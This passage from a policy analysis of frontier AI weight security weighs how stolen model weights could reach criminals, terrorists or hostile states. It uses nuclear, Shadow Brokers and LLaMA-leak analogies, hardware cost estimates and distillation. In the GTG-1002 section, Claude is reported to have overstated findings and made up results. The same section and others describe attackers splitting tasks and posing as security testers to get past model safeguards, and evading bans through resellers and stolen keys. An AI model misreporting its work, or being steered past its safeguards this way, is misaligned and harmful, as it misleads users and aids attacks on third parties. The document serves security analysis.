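Criminals can't simply rent these abilities. AISI tested the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, but a paying customer has to get past refusals and monitoring. Open-weight models have no such monitoring, but they are less capable. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, finished the simulated network once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 out of 41. A gang using Kimi K3 would probably still have to buy its best exploits from people like Williams.

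In AISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. If open-weight models stay this close behind, criminals will soon have the capabilities that the best closed models had in mid-2026, and no one will be monitoring how they use them. Ten people could then do work that used to take a much larger team, though they would still lack a state's spies, legal cover and control over communications. RAND's estimate of what a criminal syndicate can do dates from 2024, before models could do any of this, so developers that rely on it should revise it whenever a stronger open-weight model appears.

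## Whether weights stolen by a state would reach non-state groups

A non-state group that can't get past a frontier developer's defences may still end up with the weights if a state steals them first. The state might then give them away, lose control of them or let one of its companies publish them. Anyone who argues for SL5 to meet the misuse goal has to show that weights stolen by a state are fairly likely to reach such groups, because SL3 may already stop most of them from stealing the weights directly.

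Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a state stole frontier weights and they then reached criminals or terrorists. This is weak evidence that it won't happen, because nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen such weights at all. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports no loss of weights. The best evidence comes from other things that governments try to keep from spreading, mainly nuclear weapons and hacking tools.

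### Why states don't give bombs to terrorists

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, ask whether a government could give a terrorist group a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous. Fear of such a transfer was one of the main justifications for invading Iraq in 2003. They reason that a leader who didn't care about retaliation would attack directly, with a missile or special forces. Only a leader who wanted to avoid retaliation would have a reason to use terrorists, and the plan would make sense only if investigators were unlikely to trace the bomb back to the state.

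Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press studied a decade of conventional ones. They found that investigators identify the perpetrator much more often when more people die. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the share of attacks traced to a perpetrator was 40% for those with at most four deaths and 73% for those with more than 100. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of their article, Lieber and Press put the share at 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, though there were only 37 such attacks, of which investigators solved 36. Even at 73%, a leader would have only about a one-in-four chance that the attack went unsolved.

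Lieber and Press expect that investigators could then easily trace the terrorist group to its sponsor. A government would trust such a mission only to a group it had worked with for years. Pakistan would hardly stake its future on Hezbollah, an Iranian client, nor would Iran on the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba. The list of suspects would also be short, because a typical group has one sponsor or at most two, and Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear bomb or the material for one. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they add that investigators solve these cases mostly through intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, and that analysis of the bomb's isotopes matters much less.

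### How a gift of weights would differ

Much of this applies to an attack that terrorists plan with a stolen model. Investigators would still use every tool they have to search for those responsible, and they would suspect the group's usual sponsor first. A government that gave weights to a group it expected to kill thousands of people would therefore be taking almost as great a risk as if it gave the group a bomb.

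A state that passed on stolen weights would have a better chance of hiding its part than one that supplied nuclear material. A nuclear explosion shows that somebody supplied the material, but investigators of a pathogen release might never learn that the attackers had used an AI model. Even if they did, the attackers could have used an open-weight model, tricked a commercial service into helping, or stolen the weights themselves, rather than getting the weights from a state. A seized copy might not help much, because it would match the original weights and so identify the company that trained the model but not the state that passed it on.

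A government could also claim that somebody else had taken the copy. One reader of the 2013 summary suggested that a state with loosely controlled security services might escape the worst retaliation by blaming a rogue faction. Press answered that no sane leader would risk his country on the hope that his enemies would show mercy. The excuse would be more believable for weights, because somebody can copy a file without removing the original, while a stolen bomb would be missing from an inventory.

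A state gives up less by sharing a stolen model with a non-state group than by handing over a bomb, because it keeps its own copy. But it no longer has exclusive use of the model. If the group sold its copy on, or the police seized it, the developer might learn of the theft and warn the people whose systems the model could be used to attack. The state couldn't take the copy back, and the group might later use it against the state.

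A cautious state sponsor could instead run the model itself and send the group only the answers. The group then wouldn't need its own hardware, which can cost millions of dollars for the most capable open-weight models at full capacity (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). So terrorists could benefit from a state's theft even if the state is unlikely to give them the weights, and protecting the weights only against non-state thieves would not prevent this kind of help.

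States may also be less careful about crimes that kill nobody. Most of the least deadly attacks in Lieber and Press's data went unsolved, and few governments would go to war over a theft of money. A government that shelters a ransomware gang might give it a stolen model to help it break into companies. The gang would then have the whole model, including any ability to help with pathogens, even if the government had never intended a mass killing.

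### The Shadow Brokers

Governments also lose secrets they never meant to share. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools that it said came from the NSA. It failed to get the price it wanted, according to *Threat Advisory* (2017), a running log by the security company mnemonic. On 14 April 2017 the group published a large set of the agency's tools for attacking Microsoft Windows, including one called EternalBlue. Roberts (2017), in *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*, reported a widespread belief that the group had ties to the Russian government.

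Microsoft had repaired some of the flaws a month earlier, but many computers still lacked the update. According to the encyclopedia article *The Shadow Brokers*, the leaked tools infected more than 200,000 systems within two weeks. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, the ransomware WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread around the world, and did billions of dollars of damage. NotPetya, which some people call the most destructive cyberattack in history, followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine and used the same exploit to help it spread.

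A state that had stolen weights would badly want to keep them secret, much as the NSA wanted to protect the hacking tools it lost. The CIA also lost hacking tools in the same period. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that exploits held by governments had "repeatedly" leaked and caused widespread damage (Fortune, 2017). A defender therefore can't assume that a competent spy agency would keep a stolen model secret.

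If the Shadow Brokers did work for Russia, then Russia took secret American hacking tools and published them. It may have cared more about embarrassing the United States than about using the tools itself. A government without the chips or companies to make much use of a frontier model might also choose to publish weights it had stolen.

The case is weaker evidence about non-state groups than it first appears. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so states were probably behind both of the best-known attacks. Exploits are also easier to lose than weights. They are small and run on ordinary computers, and a spy who uses one has to send it to the target's machine, where a defender or another attacker may find it. A state can use a stolen model for years while keeping the weights inside its own data centre.

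A leaked model would be harder to deal with. Microsoft's update protected every computer whose owner installed it, but no update could disable copies of a model. Defenders would have to fix each software flaw that attackers found with the model, and they have no equivalent fix for a new pathogen.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case, as CyberScoop reported. In early March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

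Meta had already given the weights to people outside the company, so nobody had to beat its security to leak them. The leak shows how little control a developer keeps once outsiders have the files, but not that a model held at one guarded site would also leak.

The risk of a leak rises sharply with the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 500 holders, it is more than 99%. A state that stole a model could get more use from it by sending copies to its armed forces, universities and AI companies, but it would then be relying on all of them to keep the weights secret.

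### Selling the copy or losing it to another thief

Someone trusted with the stolen model might sell it. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, observes that Lieber and Press assume nuclear material would come from a state rather than an individual, such as the renegade Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. A threat to bomb a country does less to restrain an official who sells its secrets for his own profit.

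Peter Williams sold his employer's exploit components to a broker that openly counted the Russian government among its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the broker's owner had also set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to do business in Asia and the Middle East. Someone who sells through such a network may not know who the final buyer is.

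An official with access to a stolen frontier model would probably try to sell it to a government before he approached terrorists, because a government could pay more and protect him afterwards. He would also need to smuggle out terabytes of data, far more than Williams took. In China, he might also face heavier penalties. Business Standard's *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models* reports that officials there have discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. That discussion was mainly about protecting Chinese models, but a government worried about leaks of its own technology would probably guard a stolen model as well.

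CSO Online's *Coruna iOS exploit kit moved from spy tool to mass criminal campaign* (2026) reports that the iPhone exploit kit Coruna passed from suspected Russian spies to criminals, but that Google could not establish how. Defenders therefore can't learn from this case whether to worry more about sales, leaks or theft. Stolen weights, like that outdated kit, may reach criminals only when the state no longer has much reason to guard them.

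A non-state group might also steal the weights from the state that stole them. In the nuclear case, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft from a state much more realistic than a gift from one. In 2013 the world held about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a tiny fraction of which is enough for a crude bomb, and Russia and Pakistan had well-documented security problems. There is no publicly known case of stolen AI weights being stolen again.

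The danger depends on where the state keeps its copy. Suppose an OC5 operation steals the weights from a developer with SL4 protection, and the state passes them to one of its own companies, which has only SL1 protection. A criminal group that could never have stolen the weights from the developer might be able to steal them from that company. The group would first have to find out that the company had them, which the state would be trying to hide.

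The developer's government could do little about the company's poor security. Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations examined how to encourage states to guard their nuclear material better, as well as how to deter them from giving it away. Most governments with nuclear weapons admit having them, but a government with stolen weights would deny it, so outsiders could hardly inspect or help secure its storage.

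If the weights reach a terrorist group, threats of retaliation may no longer deter their misuse. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warn that some groups, such as ISIS, seek retaliation because they hope to start a wider war. A state has reason not to arm such a group, but the weights could leak or be stolen again without the state's consent.

### Publication by the thief's own companies

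China has the hackers to steal a frontier model and companies that regularly publish the weights of their best models. A Chinese company would be reckless to publish stolen American weights unchanged, because the original developer could compare the files with its own and prove the theft. Publishing them would also give the model to every other country, including China's rivals.

A company could more safely use the stolen model to improve its own, perhaps by training on the stolen model's outputs, and release the result under its own name. The new model might lack some of the original's abilities, but it could still give anyone with suitable hardware capabilities from a closed model. The original developer would also find the theft much harder to prove.

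Lieber and Press's argument is little reassurance if a Chinese company publishes the model. The company isn't sponsoring a terrorist group, and its government doesn't have to trust terrorists with a secret. If a terrorist later used the model, the victims' government would find it hard to treat China as it would a state that had supplied a bomb.

China has strong reasons to keep publishing model weights. According to Webster, open releases put Chinese technology into use around the world, attract investors and skilled workers, and challenge the high prices of American companies. Open release may also suit a company short of chips, which may struggle to serve many customers while it trains its next model, because users of an open-weight model supply their own computers. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more openness and sharing in AI.

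In the same speech, Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two aims. The government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so he infers that officials found the risks of recent models acceptable. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the government already watches the domestic internet so closely.

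In a sign of caution, the July meetings at which officials discussed penalties for theft also covered limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones, though it was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect. Alibaba has also withheld a flagship model, but *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a newsletter post about the meetings, attributes that decision to business reasons, which makes it weaker evidence of government policy.

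Beijing might be more cautious about allowing the open release of a model improved by theft, since it could be better at attacking Chinese systems than anything Chinese companies had published before. But officials would have to recognise the danger before the release, because copies would stay online even if the company later withdrew the model. As long as China allows open releases, publication is probably the most likely of these routes, because nobody involved has to betray a government or deliberately help a terrorist.

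### Comparing direct and indirect theft

A non-state group might steal a developer's weights directly, or it might get them after a state has stolen them. The developer can estimate the second risk by multiplying the chance that a state steals the weights by the chance that they then reach such a group, and compare the result with the first. In an example with invented numbers, a non-state group has a 2% chance of stealing the weights directly under SL3, a state has a 30% chance, and weights stolen by a state have a 10% chance of reaching a non-state group. The indirect risk is 30% × 10%, or 3%, which is higher than the direct risk of 2%.

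The table shows how the indirect risk changes with the two guesses.

| Chance of state theft | 1% chance of onward transfer | 5% chance | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 3% | 6% | 18% |

If the chance of state theft is 30%, the indirect route through a state becomes more dangerous than direct theft by non-state groups once the chance that the state passes the weights on exceeds about 7%. If the chance of state theft is 60%, the threshold falls to about 3%. A developer confident that the chance of transfer is below the threshold should spend its next dollar on stopping criminals and insiders, while one that expects it to be above the threshold gains more by keeping out states.

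Whether SL3 is enough depends on how much total risk the developer will accept. With the original numbers, the total is just under 5% if the two routes are independent. A developer might accept that for a model that makes known attacks somewhat easier. If it would accept only 3%, the indirect route could add no more than about 1%. With a 30% chance of state theft, SL3 would then be enough only if the chance of onward transfer was at most about 3.4%. For a model that could help someone kill millions, even the 2% chance of direct theft might be too high, in which case SL3 would not be enough whatever the state did with its copy.

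The chance of onward transfer also depends on which state steals the weights. Suppose a powerful state has a 30% chance of stealing them but would guard them well, so stolen weights would have only a 2% chance of reaching a non-state group. A weaker state has a 10% chance of stealing them, but it is careless and friendly with criminals, so the chance of onward transfer after a theft is 20%. The powerful state adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk that a non-state group gets the weights, and the weaker state adds 2 percentage points.

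If SL4 cut the weaker state's chance of theft from 10% to 2% and did nothing to stop the powerful one, the indirect risk would fall from about 2.6% to 1%. Going on to SL5 could cut the powerful state's share of that risk by at most 0.6 percentage points. With numbers like these, the misuse goal would justify more than SL3 but perhaps not SL5.

Deterrence could lower both chances without any change in the developer's security. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. A government could also warn that it would hold a state that stole weights responsible for harm done with the stolen copy, even if that state claimed to have lost it. The threat would deter less if the government couldn't prove who had stolen the weights.

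The result for the powerful state could reverse if its companies were likely to release a model built from the stolen one. The chance of onward transfer might then be 30% instead of 2%, and that state alone would add 9%. The misuse goal would then give the developer a strong reason to want SL5, unless those companies would soon publish an equally dangerous model without stealing anything.

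## What a rival state could do with a stolen model as a weapon

A state that uses a stolen model as a weapon can do great harm even if it never shares or leaks the copy and never overtakes anyone in AI, so preventing this is a separate goal. The states that pose this threat may not be the ones competing for a technological lead.

States already use American models for hacking, intelligence work, weapons research and propaganda without stealing them, and they can download Chinese models whose weights are public. The value of a stolen copy as a weapon therefore depends on how much it would add to what states can already do with these models.

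### A campaign that needed no theft

The best-documented case is a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which the company disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues hacking campaigns, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

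The model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes checking and approving the result. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told the model they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences.

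Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. They would have had the same problem with a stolen copy, at least until they had trained it further.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it found them and warned the victims. The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but couldn't remove intruders from victims' networks. The group had apparently already handed its access to some of those networks to other teams.

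### What a stolen copy adds

The table compares three ways a state can use a powerful model. The last two columns assume the state runs the model on its own computers.

| | Developer's service | Open-weight model | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the requests | The developer | Only the user | Only the thief |
| Who can end access | The developer or its government | Nobody | Nobody |
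| Safeguards | Refusal training, plus filters and monitoring around the model | Refusal training, which the user can remove | Refusal training, which the thief can remove |
| Private fine-tuning | Only what the developer offers | Yes | Yes |
| Capability | Very high, though developers restrict their most dangerous models | Usually some months behind | The highest, including unreleased models |

For a state, stolen weights are better than a developer's service in every row of the table, but better than an open-weight model only in the last. A state can download an open-weight model and get privacy, freedom from bans and the ability to retrain it, so weights are worth stealing only for the extra capability.

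Bans are also easier to get around than they seem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes users in blocked countries who regained access through resellers, false identities and stolen access keys. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. But developers have more success keeping such users away from their most dangerous models. A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

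### Cyber operations

The Russian and Chinese hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report achieved a lot with commercially available models. A Russian espionage group targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set up a system to search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

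Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. A state that stole the weights of such a model would therefore have a more capable model than these groups used. It would no longer need to disguise its requests as security tests. It could also fine-tune the model on its own collection of exploits and on data from its targets' networks, which an intelligence service would be reluctant to send to an American company.

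How much a rival state would gain from a stolen model depends on how capable the models available for download are. In a report on Chinese open-weight models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China write that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen add that a user could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars.

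The chairmen want Congress to act against Chinese models, and they attribute the comparison to an American developer they don't name. They also cite a US government finding that Zhipu's model is the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but that finding doesn't show the model equals Mythos Preview. If the comparison is right, a hostile state could have had most of Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits by waiting five months. It would still gain from stealing whatever American developers had built in the meantime.

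### Intelligence analysis

A user in China who claimed to lead a three-person team of defence intelligence writers asked Claude to help identify the supplier of a part in a foreign microwave weapon. The team also used Claude for a 23-page report to its leaders on another country's microwave weapons. The team worked from public and commercial sources, according to Anthropic's description. Anthropic could see enough of the work to tell which weapons interested the team and whom it was writing for.

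An intelligence service with its own copy could also use the model to analyse intercepted calls, stolen emails and reports from its spies without revealing them to an American company. It can do this with an open-weight model too. Much of the work is sorting, translating and summarising, and a model from last year may be good enough for that. A stolen frontier model would help most with harder problems, such as using scattered clues to work out how a foreign weapon functions.

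### Weapons research

A stolen model could help weapons research more than the same model used through its developer, because developers put filters around their models to block the most dangerous biological questions. These filters are separate programs, and a thief has no reason to run them.

Anthropic describes five biological cases, several of them linked to state research, though it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. In one, its filter blocked requests for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. Their requests came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later sent biology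 questions to other companies' more permissive models.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, which gave mainly clerical help. With stolen weights, the researcher could have used the best model available without those filters.

A state is far better placed than weaker actors to act on a model's advice about known weapons, though Google may be right that weaker actors gain most from it. The bird flu researcher probably had physical access to the viruses, and a state can supply the laboratories and trained staff that a terrorist cell usually lacks. A state's weapons programme could also fine-tune the model on secret experimental results.

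These cases suggest that theft will become more valuable as developers tighten access, though they don't show that a stolen model would let a state build a weapon it couldn't build otherwise. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities is to limit them to verified users. If other developers agree, scientists in state weapons programmes will lose even the limited help they get today, and theft will become one of the few ways to get a model better than the open ones.

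### Influence operations

Stolen weights would help a rival state least with propaganda. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for a local radio station, draw up staff contracts and forge government documents. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator switched to anonymous sources. A stolen model without safeguards would have made that workaround unnecessary, but an open-weight model would have done the same.

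Most of the influence operations Anthropic found reached few real people. The widest audiences came from state-run or state-backed radio and television, which already had listeners and viewers. Better text doesn't give a government an audience, though this could change if frontier models became much more persuasive than open ones. Google's manipulation threshold is meant to detect that danger.

### How much hardware a thief needs

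The thief also has to run the model. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 gives a rough idea. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

Moonshot gives this figure for serving many users efficiently, but a single copy can run on much less. The weights use a four-bit format, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Each parameter therefore takes half a byte, and all 2.8 trillion take about 1.4 terabytes. Eight chips would each hold 175 gigabytes, plus some working memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide for a program that runs AI models, gives a minimum of eight of the newest Nvidia or AMD chips and recommends several eight-chip machines for heavy traffic.

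The table shows what this might cost, assuming a chip rents for $5 an hour. The actual price varies with the chip and the length of the contract.

| Scale | Chips | Approximate rent per month | Who could probably afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at the minimum | 8 | $29,000 | A criminal group for years; a small cell for days |
| One copy at Moonshot's recommended size | 64 | $234,000 | A rich criminal group for a few months; almost any state |
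| A thousand copies at the minimum | 8,000 | $29 million | A major power, or a smaller state that made it a priority |

On these figures, an amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could run one copy for about 25 hours. A criminal syndicate with the OC3 budget of $1 million could run the 64-chip version for about four months, if it had spent nothing on the theft.

A state would rarely need a thousand copies for the uses described above. One copy can answer many requests at once, because all the conversations share the weights loaded on the chips. If an eight-chip machine could run 20 hacking agents, a state could run 1,000 agents on 50 machines, or 400 chips. By comparison, GTG-1002 attacked only about thirty organisations. Thousands of copies matter more to a government that wants to automate AI research, and so to who leads in AI.

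Besides money, a thief needs software that fits the model's design. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that K3 broke most of the assumptions in existing software for running models. LMSYS, which develops such software, had programs ready on release day for running K3 and training it further, but it had worked on them with Nvidia and K3's developer, Moonshot. Someone who stole a secret model would get no such help and would have to steal the developer's software too or write their own. This could stop a small cell and delay a criminal group, but most intelligence services could hire engineers to write the software.

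The hardware needed to run a stolen model keeps out most small cells but very few governments. Export controls would probably not stop a state from getting a few dozen chips. Anthropic describes a buyer who used Claude to plan the shipment of restricted goods to a Russian recipient through a third country to get around European trade controls. Renting chips abroad is easier still, but the provider could then cut the state off, a risk it stole the weights partly to avoid.

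### Whether defenders can adapt

Google recommends only level 2+ for models that are good at cyberattacks, because it expects defenders to automate their work and society to adapt after a theft.

In the attacks that Anthropic studied, hackers got in mostly by familiar means, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise conclude that AI doesn't yet get attackers into systems with basic security measures in place. Those measures help against every attacker, including one with a stolen model. And if an equally capable open-weight model appears within five months, stronger protection for the original keeps that capability from hostile states for five months at most.

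But many organisations adapt slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites press reports that the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a model from DeepSeek. If so, some of the richest companies in a technologically advanced country had not adapted even to tools that anyone can download.

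When a security company learned to recognise the Russian group's malware, the group's agents changed it automatically. Anthropic warns that capable attackers may now be able to get past new detection methods faster than defenders can introduce them.

Google's argument also assumes that defenders will have AI about as good as the thief's. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew both models everywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A state that had stolen the models would have kept its copies, and could have used them against companies that had just lost access.

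A patient state could also hide what it had, using the model to collect unknown security flaws in peacetime and then exploiting them all at the start of a war. Society can't adapt to attacks it hasn't seen. A few months of access to the model might be enough to build the collection.

Google's reasoning seems right for a model that is only slightly better than the open ones. It is much weaker for a model like Mythos during the months when selected companies are using it to repair their systems, because a theft would end the head start they need to adapt. The argument also covers only cyberattack, and the same weights may contain knowledge useful for designing a pathogen.

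### The states a developer should plan for

China and Russia are the obvious suspects, but a state with weaker hackers may have as much reason to steal a model. Anthropic found three Iranian propaganda operations that used foreign telephone numbers and disguised their location to get access to Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that other cases in the same investigation had links to Yemen. North Korea, which spends heavily on hacking, is also a suspect.

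Stealing an American model would put China only months ahead, because its own developers are only months behind the American ones. Iran and North Korea would also gain only some months, because they can already download Chinese open-weight models. Those two countries would gain much more from a theft if China stopped publishing its best models, as its officials have considered. China would still have its own models, but a country with no serious AI industry would have to steal one or fall behind. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Most other governments can't afford to train a comparable model, but they can find enough chips to run one.

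The best hackers in second-tier states such as Iran and North Korea probably belong in OC4, since they lack the access that OC5 attackers have built up over decades. A developer that stopped at SL3 would therefore leave its models vulnerable to theft by many of the governments most likely to use them for attacks. It needs at least SL4 to keep states from using its models as weapons.

China could mount an OC5 operation to steal a model. But if it wanted the model only as a weapon, it would have little reason to steal one that its own companies will match in six months. It might do so if it expected a war before then, or if the model could do something no Chinese model was close to doing. In those cases SL4 would not be enough. For most models, the attacker to plan for is an intelligence service running an ordinary operation.

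## Whether stolen weights would decide who leads in AI

Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead with a single click. His warning combines the claim that a rival who stole the best American model would catch up with the claim that it would then keep up. The first could be true without the second, and the denial goal matters much more if both are true.

### What a lead consists of

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace modern AI capabilities mainly to computing power, data and algorithms. A developer also needs skilled people to combine them. A thief who takes the weights gets the benefit of everything that went into one model but not the means to make the next one. Distillation and the theft of what RAND calls algorithmic insights (techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better) each transfer a different part of the lead.

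| Part of the lead | Stealing the weights | Distilling the model | Stealing insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of the newest model | All of them | Those that show in its answers | None directly |
| Training methods | Some, because weights reveal part of how a developer made them | A few hints | The methods themselves |
| Training data | None, though the model can write new examples | The answers, which become training data | Ways of collecting and cleaning data |
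| Chips | None | None, but the distiller needs fewer | None, but the thief needs fewer |
| Skilled people | None | None | None, unless a researcher changes sides |

The things that stolen weights don't provide matter because a frontier model is soon out of date. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Developers have also been increasing the computing power they use to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, these rates mean that each year's best models are trained with about fifteen times as much effective computing power as the previous year's.

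### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a model, a company collects many prompts, such as programming tasks and maths problems. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and records the answers and any visible reasoning. It can discard bad answers, for instance by running code to see if it works. It trains its own model, the student, to give a higher probability to each word of the remaining answers. The student learns ways of solving problems that the teacher's developer spent heavily to produce.

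On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* quotes the agencies' claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The models they copied from included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

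The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likly with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than accusing the government of directing them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models. They said Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

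China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as baseless the next day. In the translation published in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' own reports show them extensively distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and of using security agencies to protect a monopoly. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

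The amount of capability that distillation transfers matters more to who leads in AI than whether distillation is wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that Chinese models should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but the actual lag is about half that. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as quadrupling the number of chips that Chinese companies have would. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

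Distillation may not account for all of the difference. Chinese companies also have talented researchers and have found ways to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is poor evidence either way. The company reported that the figure covered only the final training run, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The American agencies add that the figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

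### What distillation leaves behind

A student model learns only from the teacher model's outputs, so it may not pick up abilities that the distiller never asks about, and it will not learn answers that the developer's filters block. Many developers also hide most of a model's reasoning. The agencies described prompts that get a model to make up an account of how it reached an earlier answer, but this account may differ from the reasoning the model used. The distiller also needs a good model of its own to train, which takes chips and skilled staff.

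These gaps may be hard to see from outside. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A student model trained on many coding and maths problems will do well on tests of similar problems but may do worse on tasks its training left out. Anthropic also argues, according to Fox News, that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

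A company that distils a model also has to wait until it can use that model. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, concluded that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. That is roughly right for a company that only distils, since it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't follow for companies that also do their own research.

Someone who steals the weights has none of these problems and can take a model before its release. The thief can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, and a student model learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen words alone.

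For the denial goal, then, guarding the weights protects only what a rival can't get more easily through the developer's own service. If distillation already closes half the gap, perfect security for a released model preserves at most the other half. A rival that can distil also has less reason to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the weights. But nobody outside the company can send prompts to an unreleased model, so a rival can't distil it, and guarding its weights blocks theft as well.

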